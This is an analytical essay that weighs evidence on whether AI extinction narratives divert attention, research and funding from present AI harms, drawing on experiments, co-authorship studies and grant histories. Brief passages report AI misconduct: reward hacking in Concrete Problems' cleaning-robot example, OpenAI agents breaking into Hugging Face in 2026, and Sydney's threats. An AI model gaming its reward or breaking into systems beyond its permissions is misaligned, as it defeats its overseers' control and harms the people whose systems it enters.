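Critics of long-term concerns often say that these concerns distract people, without explaining how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in Noema, argues that public debate tends to converge on a few subjects because people and institutions have limited attention and people look to one another to decide what deserves it. If extinction is one of those subjects, it displaces another. The essay adds that work on present problems, such as the military misuse of AI, would also reduce the danger of a later catastrophe, so little would be lost by starting there.

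Extinction makes a better headline than an unfair loan decision. *AI and the falling sky*, an academic article, argues that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that are already occurring, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they direct the public debate on ethics. A company may well prefer questions about a machine it might build in ten years to questions about the data it used last year. The editors of Nature wrote in June 2023 that talk of AI destroying humanity suited technology companies and hindered regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks are not constructive.

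Sydney seems to be a good example of how a disturbing chatbot could draw attention away from other concerns. Readers of Roose's transcript who wondered whether Sydney wanted to be free may not have asked why Microsoft had released it or what it might say to a teenager.

The argument is most persuasive when it is about institutions. A person can worry about both bias and extinction without neglecting either, but a newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings, and a regulator has a limited staff. Present harms could therefore get less attention from these institutions even if no individual reader cared about them any less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar claim by Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

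The amount of news coverage of AI has not been fixed, so stories about one danger did not have to displace stories about another. In the data from Ryazanov and colleagues, articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence increased from 15 to 100, while all other AI articles increased from roughly 780 to 4,950. If the new stories displaced any others, those were probably about subjects other than AI. Alarm about one danger of a technology may also make editors more interested in its other dangers.

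### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, carried out the largest direct test. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first and third used only Americans, and half of the participants in the second were British. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be similar across groups.

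Participants then rated several possible results of AI on whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If the distraction argument holds for individuals, those who had read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than those who had read nothing. The table shows the difference between these two groups. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they also corrected for the chance that a few would appear true by luck.

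| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |

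The headlines about extinction made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised it. Participants in every group of the June experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi discount it because it did not recur in June, when they had more participants. That is reasonable, but the fall occurred mainly among British participants, and the June experiment had none, so it could not have reproduced the result. "No consistent evidence of distraction" describes the findings better than the title's unqualified claim.

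Smaller studies support the main finding. For a course project, one researcher surveyed 82 students and varied whether questions about AI safety or AI ethics came first. Students who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias and were more supportive of policies against it. Students who worried more about one subject also tended to worry more about the other, although the correlation was weak (0.28).

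An analysis of Google searches from 2022 and 2023 examined whether attention to existential risk distracted people from AI ethics. After existential risk became a prominent subject in the spring of 2023, people searched more for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" than before. When the author tried to adjust for growing interest in AI generally, searches about existential risk had no clear association with searches about most of the ethics topics. They were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an organization that campaigns against biased software, and fewer about copyright. The author, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side, conceded that the statistical model left out other likely causes and that the evidence was weak.

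### What five headlines cannot reproduce

A survey experiment is a good way to test whether a particular message changes what people say a few minutes later. But the distraction argument is about years of repeated coverage, and the experiment lacks several features of real news.

By February 2024, the participants had already lived through the pause letter, the extinction statement and a year of articles about both, so even the group that read nothing for the study had heard about AI risks before. If the 2023 coverage had already drawn people's attention away from present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

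The experiment also did not reproduce the competition for space in real news coverage. On a front page, one story replaces another, and readers may never think of a harm that gets no coverage. Participants who read about extinction did not miss a story about biased software as a result, and a questionnaire that asks people to rate the immediate harms also reminds them of those harms. Rating each problem separately makes it easy to be concerned about everything, whereas dividing a fixed budget among the problems would force people to choose.

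Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Roser excluded polls of volunteers from his comparison because they can badly misrepresent the country. Using volunteers matters less when comparing randomly assigned groups, but it makes the experiment's estimate of overall concern less reliable than Pew's. The headlines also described risks in general rather than a chatbot that had threatened someone, so the experiment does not test how people respond to a failure like Sydney.

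A randomized experiment could better test whether news coverage changes public concern. In a study published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White randomly chose when 48 mostly small American news outlets ran stories on agreed subjects. Social media discussion of each subject rose when the stories appeared. The same method could compare weeks of stories about extinction with weeks of stories about bias, but nobody seems to have tried it with AI.

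Even that experiment would leave out officials, whose attention was the more serious worry. Two government initiatives from the fall of 2023 offer conflicting evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on October 30, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. At Britain's AI safety summit on November 1 and 2, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British organizers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Critics could reasonably reply that subjects lose their place on the agenda when they are left to other bodies.

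## Papers and co-authorship in AI ethics and AI safety

Besides opinion polls and government agendas, researchers' papers can also show whether the chatbot failures changed anyone's priorities. Three works from the two years after Microsoft released Tay did much to set the direction of AI ethics and AI safety, and none of them began with a chatbot.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black people as higher risk, against 23.5 percent of white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 percent of white people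 as lower risk, against 28.0 percent of Black people.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that its scores were about equally reliable for both groups. An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| People rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk ratings that prove correct | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
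| People who do not reoffend but get a high-risk rating | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 70 (11%) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in the two groups, yet harmless people in group A are more than three times as likely to get one. The reason is that the groups reoffend at different rates. For any program that sorts people into high and low risk:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If a program's high-risk ratings prove correct equally often for two groups, but the groups reoffend at different rates, then the false alarm rate and the share of reoffenders rated low risk cannot both be the same for the two groups, unless every high-risk rating is correct.

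In the fall of 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova proved a result of this kind, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan separately proved another. Both papers discussed the ProPublica investigation. Fairness researchers also adopted ProPublica's published data as a standard test set. The field already existed, since the fairness workshops had begun in 2014, but COMPAS gave researchers a new problem to work on.

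A news story about a faulty program can change research. Angwin's team supplied data that anyone could reanalyze and started a disagreement that mathematicians could state exactly. Microsoft had disclosed so little about Tay that researchers could debate it but could do much less quantitative analysis.

### "Gender Shades"

In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. A single accuracy figure for all the faces would have hidden most of this difference.

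Buolamwini became interested in the subject as a student, when face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. A follow-up audit in 2019 found that all three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women, which is clearer evidence of influence on products than most of the chatbot cases offer. Gebru later co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", so at least one of the best-known critics of language models came to the subject from research on facial analysis.

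### *Concrete Problems* and the missing chatbot

The safety field's counterpart appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, explained their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
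- **Scalable oversight:** nobody has time to check all its work, so it has to learn from rough signals, such as whether any dirt is visible.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it applies what it learned in an office to a factory floor, where the same habits are dangerous.

Tay appears nowhere in the paper or its 170 references. The researchers had time to include it, since they were still checking web pages for the bibliography on June 13, almost three months after Tay's release. Their first sentence cites the research behind AlphaGo as an example of rapid progress.

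The closest "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) came to discussing Tay was a remark that a language model might produce offensive text while rating it, with high confidence, as acceptable. The paper gave this as an example of distributional shift, alongside a wrong medical diagnosis. It also said that systems that only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential for harm compared with machines that control, for example, an industrial process. By that standard, chatbots were among the less worrying kinds of AI.

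Amodei and colleagues listed among their inspirations informal essays that two of them had published in 2015. They were also responding to a public argument. Olah (2016) wrote in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, that most earlier discussion of the risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers needed to ground it in real machine learning. Conn (2016) described resistance to such discussion in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute. She had watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed how often researchers insisted on talking only about short-term issues.

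Tay may still have made some readers more receptive to the paper, but the documented influence is the paper's effect on chatbot research, where researchers later used its definition of an accident to describe offensive replies.

These works are hard to compare with the research on Tay by citation count. Google Scholar has listed roughly 5,000 papers that cite *Concrete Problems*, but a fair comparison needs same-day counts for the main studies of Tay, which nobody seems to have published. Even if those counts were lower, they would not prove that the Tay studies mattered less within their own field, because computer scientists publish far more papers than the communication scholars who studied the press coverage of Tay.

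### Who writes papers with whom

In a study first released in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate the two fields are. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Of these papers, 44.6 percent matched only safety keywords, 45.9 percent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent both.

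The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. If eight of a group's ten co-authorship ties connect two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, and the other two connect a safety researcher with an ethics researcher, homophily is 80 percent.

Whether 80 percent is high depends on the relative sizes of the fields. Suppose there are ten co-authorship ties, which have 20 ends. If ten ends belong to safety researchers and ten to ethics researchers, pairing the ends at random would produce about five ties that link researchers in the same field, so eight is high. But if 18 ends belong to safety researchers, random pairing would produce about eight such ties, and 80 percent would not indicate that the fields are separate.

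Roytburg and Miller found that among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties were within one field (homophily). This was clearly higher than chance, which they measured using 1,000 versions of the network with shuffled labels or rewired ties. They do not report the chance value, but their other percentages allow a rough estimate. About 47 percent of ties were between safety researchers, 36 percent between ethics researchers, and 17 percent across the fields. Random pairing would put about 49 percent of ties across the fields, so collaboration between them was about a third as common as chance would predict.

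The real separation is probably smaller than this suggests, because the same papers determine both the labels and the co-authorship ties. If two people have two papers each, and one is a safety paper they wrote together, both look at least half like safety researchers, whatever their other papers are about. Co-authors therefore tend to get matching labels. Shuffling the labels or rewiring the ties removes this effect from the comparison, so it underestimates how often co-authors' labels would match by chance. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

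The study also overstates its case by describing these collaborations as between people "exclusively focused" on one field. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 51 percent matched keywords from both lists. Someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers cannot, by definition, have written a paper together. The ties across the fields must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom the study somehow assigned to one side.

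### How fragile the links are

Roytburg and Miller also looked at indirect connections between the two fields. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have never written together but share a co-author, the shortest path between them has two steps and passes through that co-author. A few people are on a large share of such paths.

In the study's results table, the top 5 percent of authors account for 88.1 percent of the paths between the fields. The abstract, including the version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026, misstates this figure, the best known from this part of the study, by attributing over 85 percent of the connections to 5 percent of papers. The concentration is barely unusual. The top 5 percent carried 86.4 percent of the paths when labels were shuffled and 77.0 percent when ties were rewired. Most co-authorship networks depend heavily on a few prolific people,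 so the figure is weak evidence of anything specific to ethics and safety.

Another result only partly fits the description of two tight camps. The table shows the share of researcher pairs linked by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
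| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Safety researchers form a fairly dense network, while ethics researchers are scattered, perhaps because they come from law, sociology and philosophy as well as computer science. The 16.9 percent is still below the 21.5 percent that shuffled labels would produce, so the divide is real, but part of the apparent distance between the fields comes from the distance among ethics researchers themselves.

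### Where chatbot research falls in these data

The choice of papers matters more than the network statistics for judging the influence of chatbot failures. The data begin in 2020, four years after Tay and two years after "Gender Shades", so they cannot show what either changed. They also exclude journals, where the main studies of Tay's reception appeared, and preprints, so *Concrete Problems* would be missing even if it were recent enough.

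The keywords also divide research that grew out of the same failures. "Red teaming" and "jailbreaking" are on the safety list, while "hate speech" and "sexism" are on the ethics list. Researchers who provoke a chatbot into racist remarks could count as safety researchers, ethics researchers or both, depending on the words in their abstract. The instructions for the language model gave an example of a safety paper, which presented a method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content. Many people would call such a paper ethics research if the harmful content were racial abuse.

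Some later concerns may be missing altogether because the published keywords do not include "sycophancy", "sentience" or "hallucination", the usual term for invented facts. A paper about flattery in ChatGPT would be counted only if it matched another term, such as "honesty".

Co-authorship is also an indirect sign of influence, because a safety researcher can read about COMPAS and change her mind without ever writing with anyone in AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations, which are hard to interpret because people cite work they reject as well as work they build on. That choice is sensible for studying collaboration, but it misses the influence researchers often have on people who only read their work.

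### Which risks each field studies

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. Their ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no comparable conferences, so they collected 1,780 papers from an earlier survey of peer-reviewed work, 35 laboratories and other organizations, and some individual researchers. They listed risks and remedies for each field and assigned each paper up to three categories based on its title and abstract.

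| | More typical of ethics papers | More typical of safety papers | Common in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Racial disparity, facial recognition, automated decisions that people cannot appeal | Catastrophes, tampering with rewards, AI agents that collude or improve themselves | Decisions nobody can explain, poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use |
| **Remedies** | Involving affected people in design, fairer decisions, openness by institutions | Tracing a model's internal mechanisms, monitoring its written reasoning | Learning what people value, auditing, red teaming |

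Recent chatbot failures involve both AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy as a safety risk and emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics risk, but in the lawsuits against OpenAI both terms describe the same conversations. Jailbreaking began as a safety topic, but ethics papers now cover it too.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers can study different aspects of the same topic. When a model is given unfamiliar data, safety researchers mostly measure how much accuracy it loses, while ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. Only one author assigned the categories, and nobody checked them independently, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact boundaries.

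### How rarely the fields discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to assess, from the full text, how nearly every paper dealt with the other field. The model classified 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers as never referring to the other field. This is the closest either study comes to evidence about citations.

Researchers may leave out the other field's concerns without being hostile to them. Those writing about errors in image recognition, for example, have no particular reason to discuss labor rights. The safety collection also includes papers from large general laboratories, such as Google Research and Meta, so some of them may have little to do with the dispute.

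Only 32 papers, under 1 percent of the total, mainly tried to discredit the other field's position, and 26 of them were ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of a 2022 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who argued that fears of losing control of AI assume that systems work better than they often do. Another 59 papers discussed the other field seriously and tried to combine its concerns with their own. Few researchers at these conferences and laboratories build a paper around the distraction argument, however prominent it may be in newspapers and open letters.

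These counts depend on difficult judgments. When the two researchers checked 272 of the model's decisions, agreement was at first only 0.48 on how much a paper engaged with the other field and 0.38 on how far it combined the two, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and sometimes changed their own scores. The higher figures are less independent because those reasons could have influenced the researchers.

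### Are safety papers becoming more like ethics papers?

A supplementary analysis by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggests that the fields are converging. They used a program to convert each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. For each year, the researchers compared arrows from the two collections using a score that is 1 when two arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

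The scores rose over time. Safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper, without a similar shift in the other direction. Safety researchers may have learned to care about present harms from failures such as Tay's insults and Bing's threats.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not claim this, and they give a more ordinary explanation for part of the recent rise. Many researchers now write with AI tools, which tend to make scientific prose more uniform, so two abstracts on unrelated subjects could score as more similar because the same chatbot had polished both. Comparing two distant fields, such as geology and economics, over the same years would help separate the effects. If similarity between their papers had risen by the same amount, the writing tools would be the more likely cause.

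A third explanation is that researchers in both fields have studied language models since ChatGPT's release, so their abstracts share terms such as "prompt" and "user" even when the researchers ask different questions. The shared terms would then be a result of ChatGPT's success, and its failures may have contributed little.

### What a citation study would need

*The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, by Frank, summarizes his team's analysis of 60 years of AI publications. The team found that companies were overtaking universities as the central institutions in AI research, and that social scientists were less likely to cite research by companies. Frank worries that the social consequences of a system may therefore go unnoticed until after its release.

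Nearly all the famous chatbot failures involved company products or research. Each failure plausibly introduced social scientists to work they would otherwise have ignored, but Frank's team did not test this. Neither Frank's team nor the two pairs of researchers who mapped AI ethics and AI safety linked a chatbot failure to a change in citations.

A study of Tay's effect on research would need to begin several years before the failure and include a comparison subject. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that papers on abusive chatbots rose from 10 in 2015 to 30 in 2017, while papers on a similar subject that Tay's failure did not involve, such as errors in machine translation, rose from 10 to 25. Growth in AI research would then account for most of the increase in chatbot papers, and only about five papers would need another explanation. Someone would still have to read the papers to see whether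 Tay had changed the research or was only mentioned in the introductions.

Neither of the two existing collections includes ethics papers from before 2018, so they can't be used to compare papers from before and after Tay or Facebook's negotiating bots. Both cover several years on either side of Bing's "Sydney", but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within a few months of it. Conference papers take months to write and review, so responses to all three would appear together in the papers of 2023 and 2024. Separating them would require evidence in the papers themselves, such as a test built from Sydney's conversations.

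## Who funded which research, and why

Grants are easier than papers to connect with an event, because funders announce them on a particular day and usually give a reason. Most of the major funders cited an argument, a donor's existing convictions or the general spread of AI, rather than chatbot failures.

### Safety funding from Musk to the British taskforce

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, fourteen months before Tay. According to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research center on existential risk, most of the money would go to technical work. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that Musk said he donated because the institute's open letter showed that "leading AI researchers" thought safety was important. Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*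 five months earlier, so the letter probably strengthened a worry he already had.

The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants that summer and planned to give them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, made his own distraction argument at the time, saying that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

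In May 2016, about six weeks after Tay, Open Philanthropy announced that it would make AI risk a major priority. Despite the timing, Karnofsky's explanation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention Tay, and he wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of the day. He judged the subject by its importance, how neglected it was, and whether anyone could make progress on it. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. Few organizations were working on the dangers, and conversations with researchers had convinced him that some of the technical problems were ready to study.

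By these criteria, a famous failure could count against a grant, because a problem that many people rush to work on is less neglected. Karnofsky also feared that exaggerated press coverage would lead to premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile to the whole subject. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million in March 2017.

Another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some of his colleagues, who were already dedicated to improving the distant future. By the end of June it had committed $132 million to work on AI, pandemics and other subjects. FTX went bankrupt on November 11, four days before Meta released Galactica. The fund's staff resigned, many grantees never received the money they expected, and the bankruptcy lawyers tried to recover some of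 what others had received.

The collapse also makes Sydney's influence harder to estimate. It removed a major safety funder three months before Microsoft launched the new Bing, so some of the apparent growth from late 2022 to late 2023 would be recovery from an unusually low point.

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation invited proposals for research on safe learning systems and offered about $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The agency's reason was that people were using increasingly capable AI in settings where mistakes have serious consequences. The call came out in the same month as Bing's threats but was probably not a response to them, because a federal agency needs much longer than a few weeks to design a program and agree on terms with private partners.

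Britain announced a taskforce on large AI models in April, with an initial £100 million. The government wanted safe AI, British expertise and economic growth, and it modelled the taskforce on the country's COVID vaccine taskforce. The emphasis on extreme risks grew after June, when the chair went to Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay warning of a race towards "God-like AI". The debate that spring clearly influenced the taskforce, but GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement are more likely causes than Sydney.

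| Date | Safety funding | Amount | Main reason given | Nearest earlier chatbot failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Musk, through the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | AI researchers' open letter | None of the main cases |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritize AI risk | No total announced | An argument about importance, neglect and tractability | Tay, March 2016 |
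| February 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $132 million by June, for all subjects | Donors' concern for the distant future | Lee Luda, January 2021 |
| February 2023 | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | About $20 million | More capable AI in high-stakes settings | Bing's Sydney, the same month |
| April 2023 | British taskforce | £100 million at first | Safe AI and national capability | Sydney and the Belgian death, February and March 2023 |
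| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Over $1 billion expected | Faster AI progress and expected new donors | Lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide, from August 2025 |

### Ethics funding from 2017 to Humanity AI

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund began in January 2017 with $27 million. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists the donors. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, gave $5 million, and two other donors gave $1 million each.

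The donors were concerned that algorithms were influencing which news people saw, whether they qualified for loans and how they did their jobs, often without anyone noticing. Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, worried that people would train machines that amplified human biases. His concern fits COMPAS at least as well as Tay, and the announcement mentions neither. The first grants show the fund's priorities more clearly. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*, the money went to nine organizations and concentrated on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. ProPublica had published its criminal justice investigation eight months before the fund began.

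The press release's omission of Tay is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Microsoft had acquired Hoffman's company a month earlier. He probably knew about Tay and had some reason not to mention it.

In March 2019 the NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. They wanted systems that people could trust, and the topics included bias, transparency and accountability. The most recent chatbot story, the false report about Facebook's bots, was almost two years old by then. Amazon had more pressing problems. In October 2018 Reuters reported that the company had abandoned a hiring program that penalized women, and in January 2019 an audit found that its face-analysis software misclassified about 31 percent of darker-skinned women. Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected in Nature that the arrangement gave Amazon influence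 over research into its own conduct, although the NSF selected the recipients.

In November 2023, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million in response to the White House. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* says they would direct their grants towards needs that Vice President Kamala Harris had identified that day. The administration said AI was causing "significant and tangible harms", often to marginalized communities, in a statement quoted in The NonProfit Times' *10 Philanthropies Pledge $200M To AI Public Interest Initiative*. Sydney might have influenced the pledge indirectly, through the public debate that led the White House to act, but the foundations did not cite it.

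The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten foundations commit to progress on AI in the public interest* describes the foundations as "already investing" more than $200 million in the priorities, so much of this money was not new. But the pledge committed them to coordinate their work.

Humanity AI, the largest of these efforts, is a better test of whether chatbot failures influence funders, because its funders could have cited several recent failures to justify their grants. Ten foundations announced it on October 14, 2025, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). Grok had praised Hitler three months earlier, the Raines had sued OpenAI seven weeks earlier, and bereaved parents had testified before the Senate in September.

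The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* mentions no chatbot failure or chatbot-related death. The founders instead justified the initiative by citing workers' fear of being replaced, the concern that companies might take artists' work, and threats to national security and people's safety. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, objected to leaving decisions to "a handful of companies". Security is one of the initiative's five priorities, but the examples given for it are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit.

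| Date | Ethics funding | Amount | Main reason given | Nearest earlier chatbot failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million | Hidden influence of algorithms on news, loans and jobs | Tay, March 2016 |
| March 2019 | NSF and Amazon | Up to $20 million over three years | Fair and trustworthy AI | Facebook's bots, July 2017 |
| November 2023 | Ten foundations' joint pledge | Over $200 million, partly existing grants | The vice president's priorities | Sydney and the Belgian death, February and March 2023 |
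| October 2025 | Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Jobs, art, democracy and concentrated power | The Raine lawsuit, August 2025 |
| May 2026 | Humanity AI's first pooled grants | Over $18 million | Public demand for more control over AI | Lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide, from August 2025 |

Chatbot failures most plausibly influenced the 2026 grants through public opinion. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* cites Pew's finding that half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) invited community groups to apply for $10 million and again pointed to people's demands for a say in how others build and use the technology. But most of the rise in public concern came in 2023, and Sydney was only one of several possible causes.

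A highly publicized dispute about research led to new ethics funding more clearly than anything a chatbot wrote. In December 2021, a year after leaving Google over "Stochastic Parrots", a paper warning about language models, Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations. She would probably not have started it then if Google had let her publish the paper.

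### The surge in safety funding in 2026

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is 16 times the size of Musk's 2015 gift.

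Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for moving faster. AI is improving quickly, so AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years. The funder also expects other donors to bring large sums into the field, and it wants organizations to be big enough by then to spend the money well.

The post describes one AI failure, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It mentions the incident because the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, helped investigate it. Coefficient Giving's staff had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The investigation may have helped Redwood's case, but the post also praises Redwood's earlier research on controlling AI systems and does not present the break-in as the reason for the grant. The incident also involved agents acting on their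 own, which is very different from a chatbot insulting someone.

Most of the other new money depends on how well AI companies do. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that another $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. Employees and early investors who care about safety can give much more once they can sell their shares. Anthropic said in October that it would put 5 percent of its own shares into a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). The commercial success of chatbots has probably increased safety budgets more than all their failures have.

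This also makes the field vulnerable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent had asked Claude, which estimated 10 percent, and the respondent thought that was too low if anything. Chen suspects that even donors outside the companies have much of their wealth in AI. A crash could therefore cut safety research at the same time as it shrank the AI industry.

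### Did safety funding take money from ethics?

If the distraction argument holds for money, ethics funding should fall, or at least stall, when safety funding rises. Grants from two of the main ethics funders around 2023 are inconsistent with a fall. The table compares grants to three organizations before and after existential risk became a prominent subject in spring 2023.

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
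|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years ($0.11 million a year) | $1.33 million over 3 years ($0.44 million a year) |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years ($0.33 million a year) | $1.10 million over 2 years ($0.55 million a year) |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years ($0.10 million a year) | $0.35 million over 2 years ($0.18 million a year) |

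The annual amount rose in every case, but these are only three recipients, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant. MacArthur may have approved its 2023 grant before the warnings about extinction, in which case the increase isn't evidence of how those warnings affected funding.

Foundation funding for ethics research also grew later. Humanity AI's $500 million averages $100 million a year, nearly four times the entire 2017 fund. But safety funding grew much faster. Coefficient Giving alone committed about $350 million in 2025 and expected to commit $1 billion in 2026, so ethics researchers probably have a smaller share of the total than before.

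A smaller share is evidence of diversion only if the same donors would otherwise have paid for ethics research, and there is little sign of that. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz, who were supporting AI safety before the ethics fund existed. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* also reports that total giving grew by more than half in 2025, so the organization did not have to cut other subjects to pay for AI safety. The large ethics donors are mostly older foundations with a long interest in civil rights, labor, education or the arts.

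Nobody can observe how much these foundations would have given if the public had never heard that AI might cause human extinction. They might have given more, because AI ethics would have had less competition for attention, or less, because warnings from famous scientists helped make AI a subject that every large foundation needed to consider.

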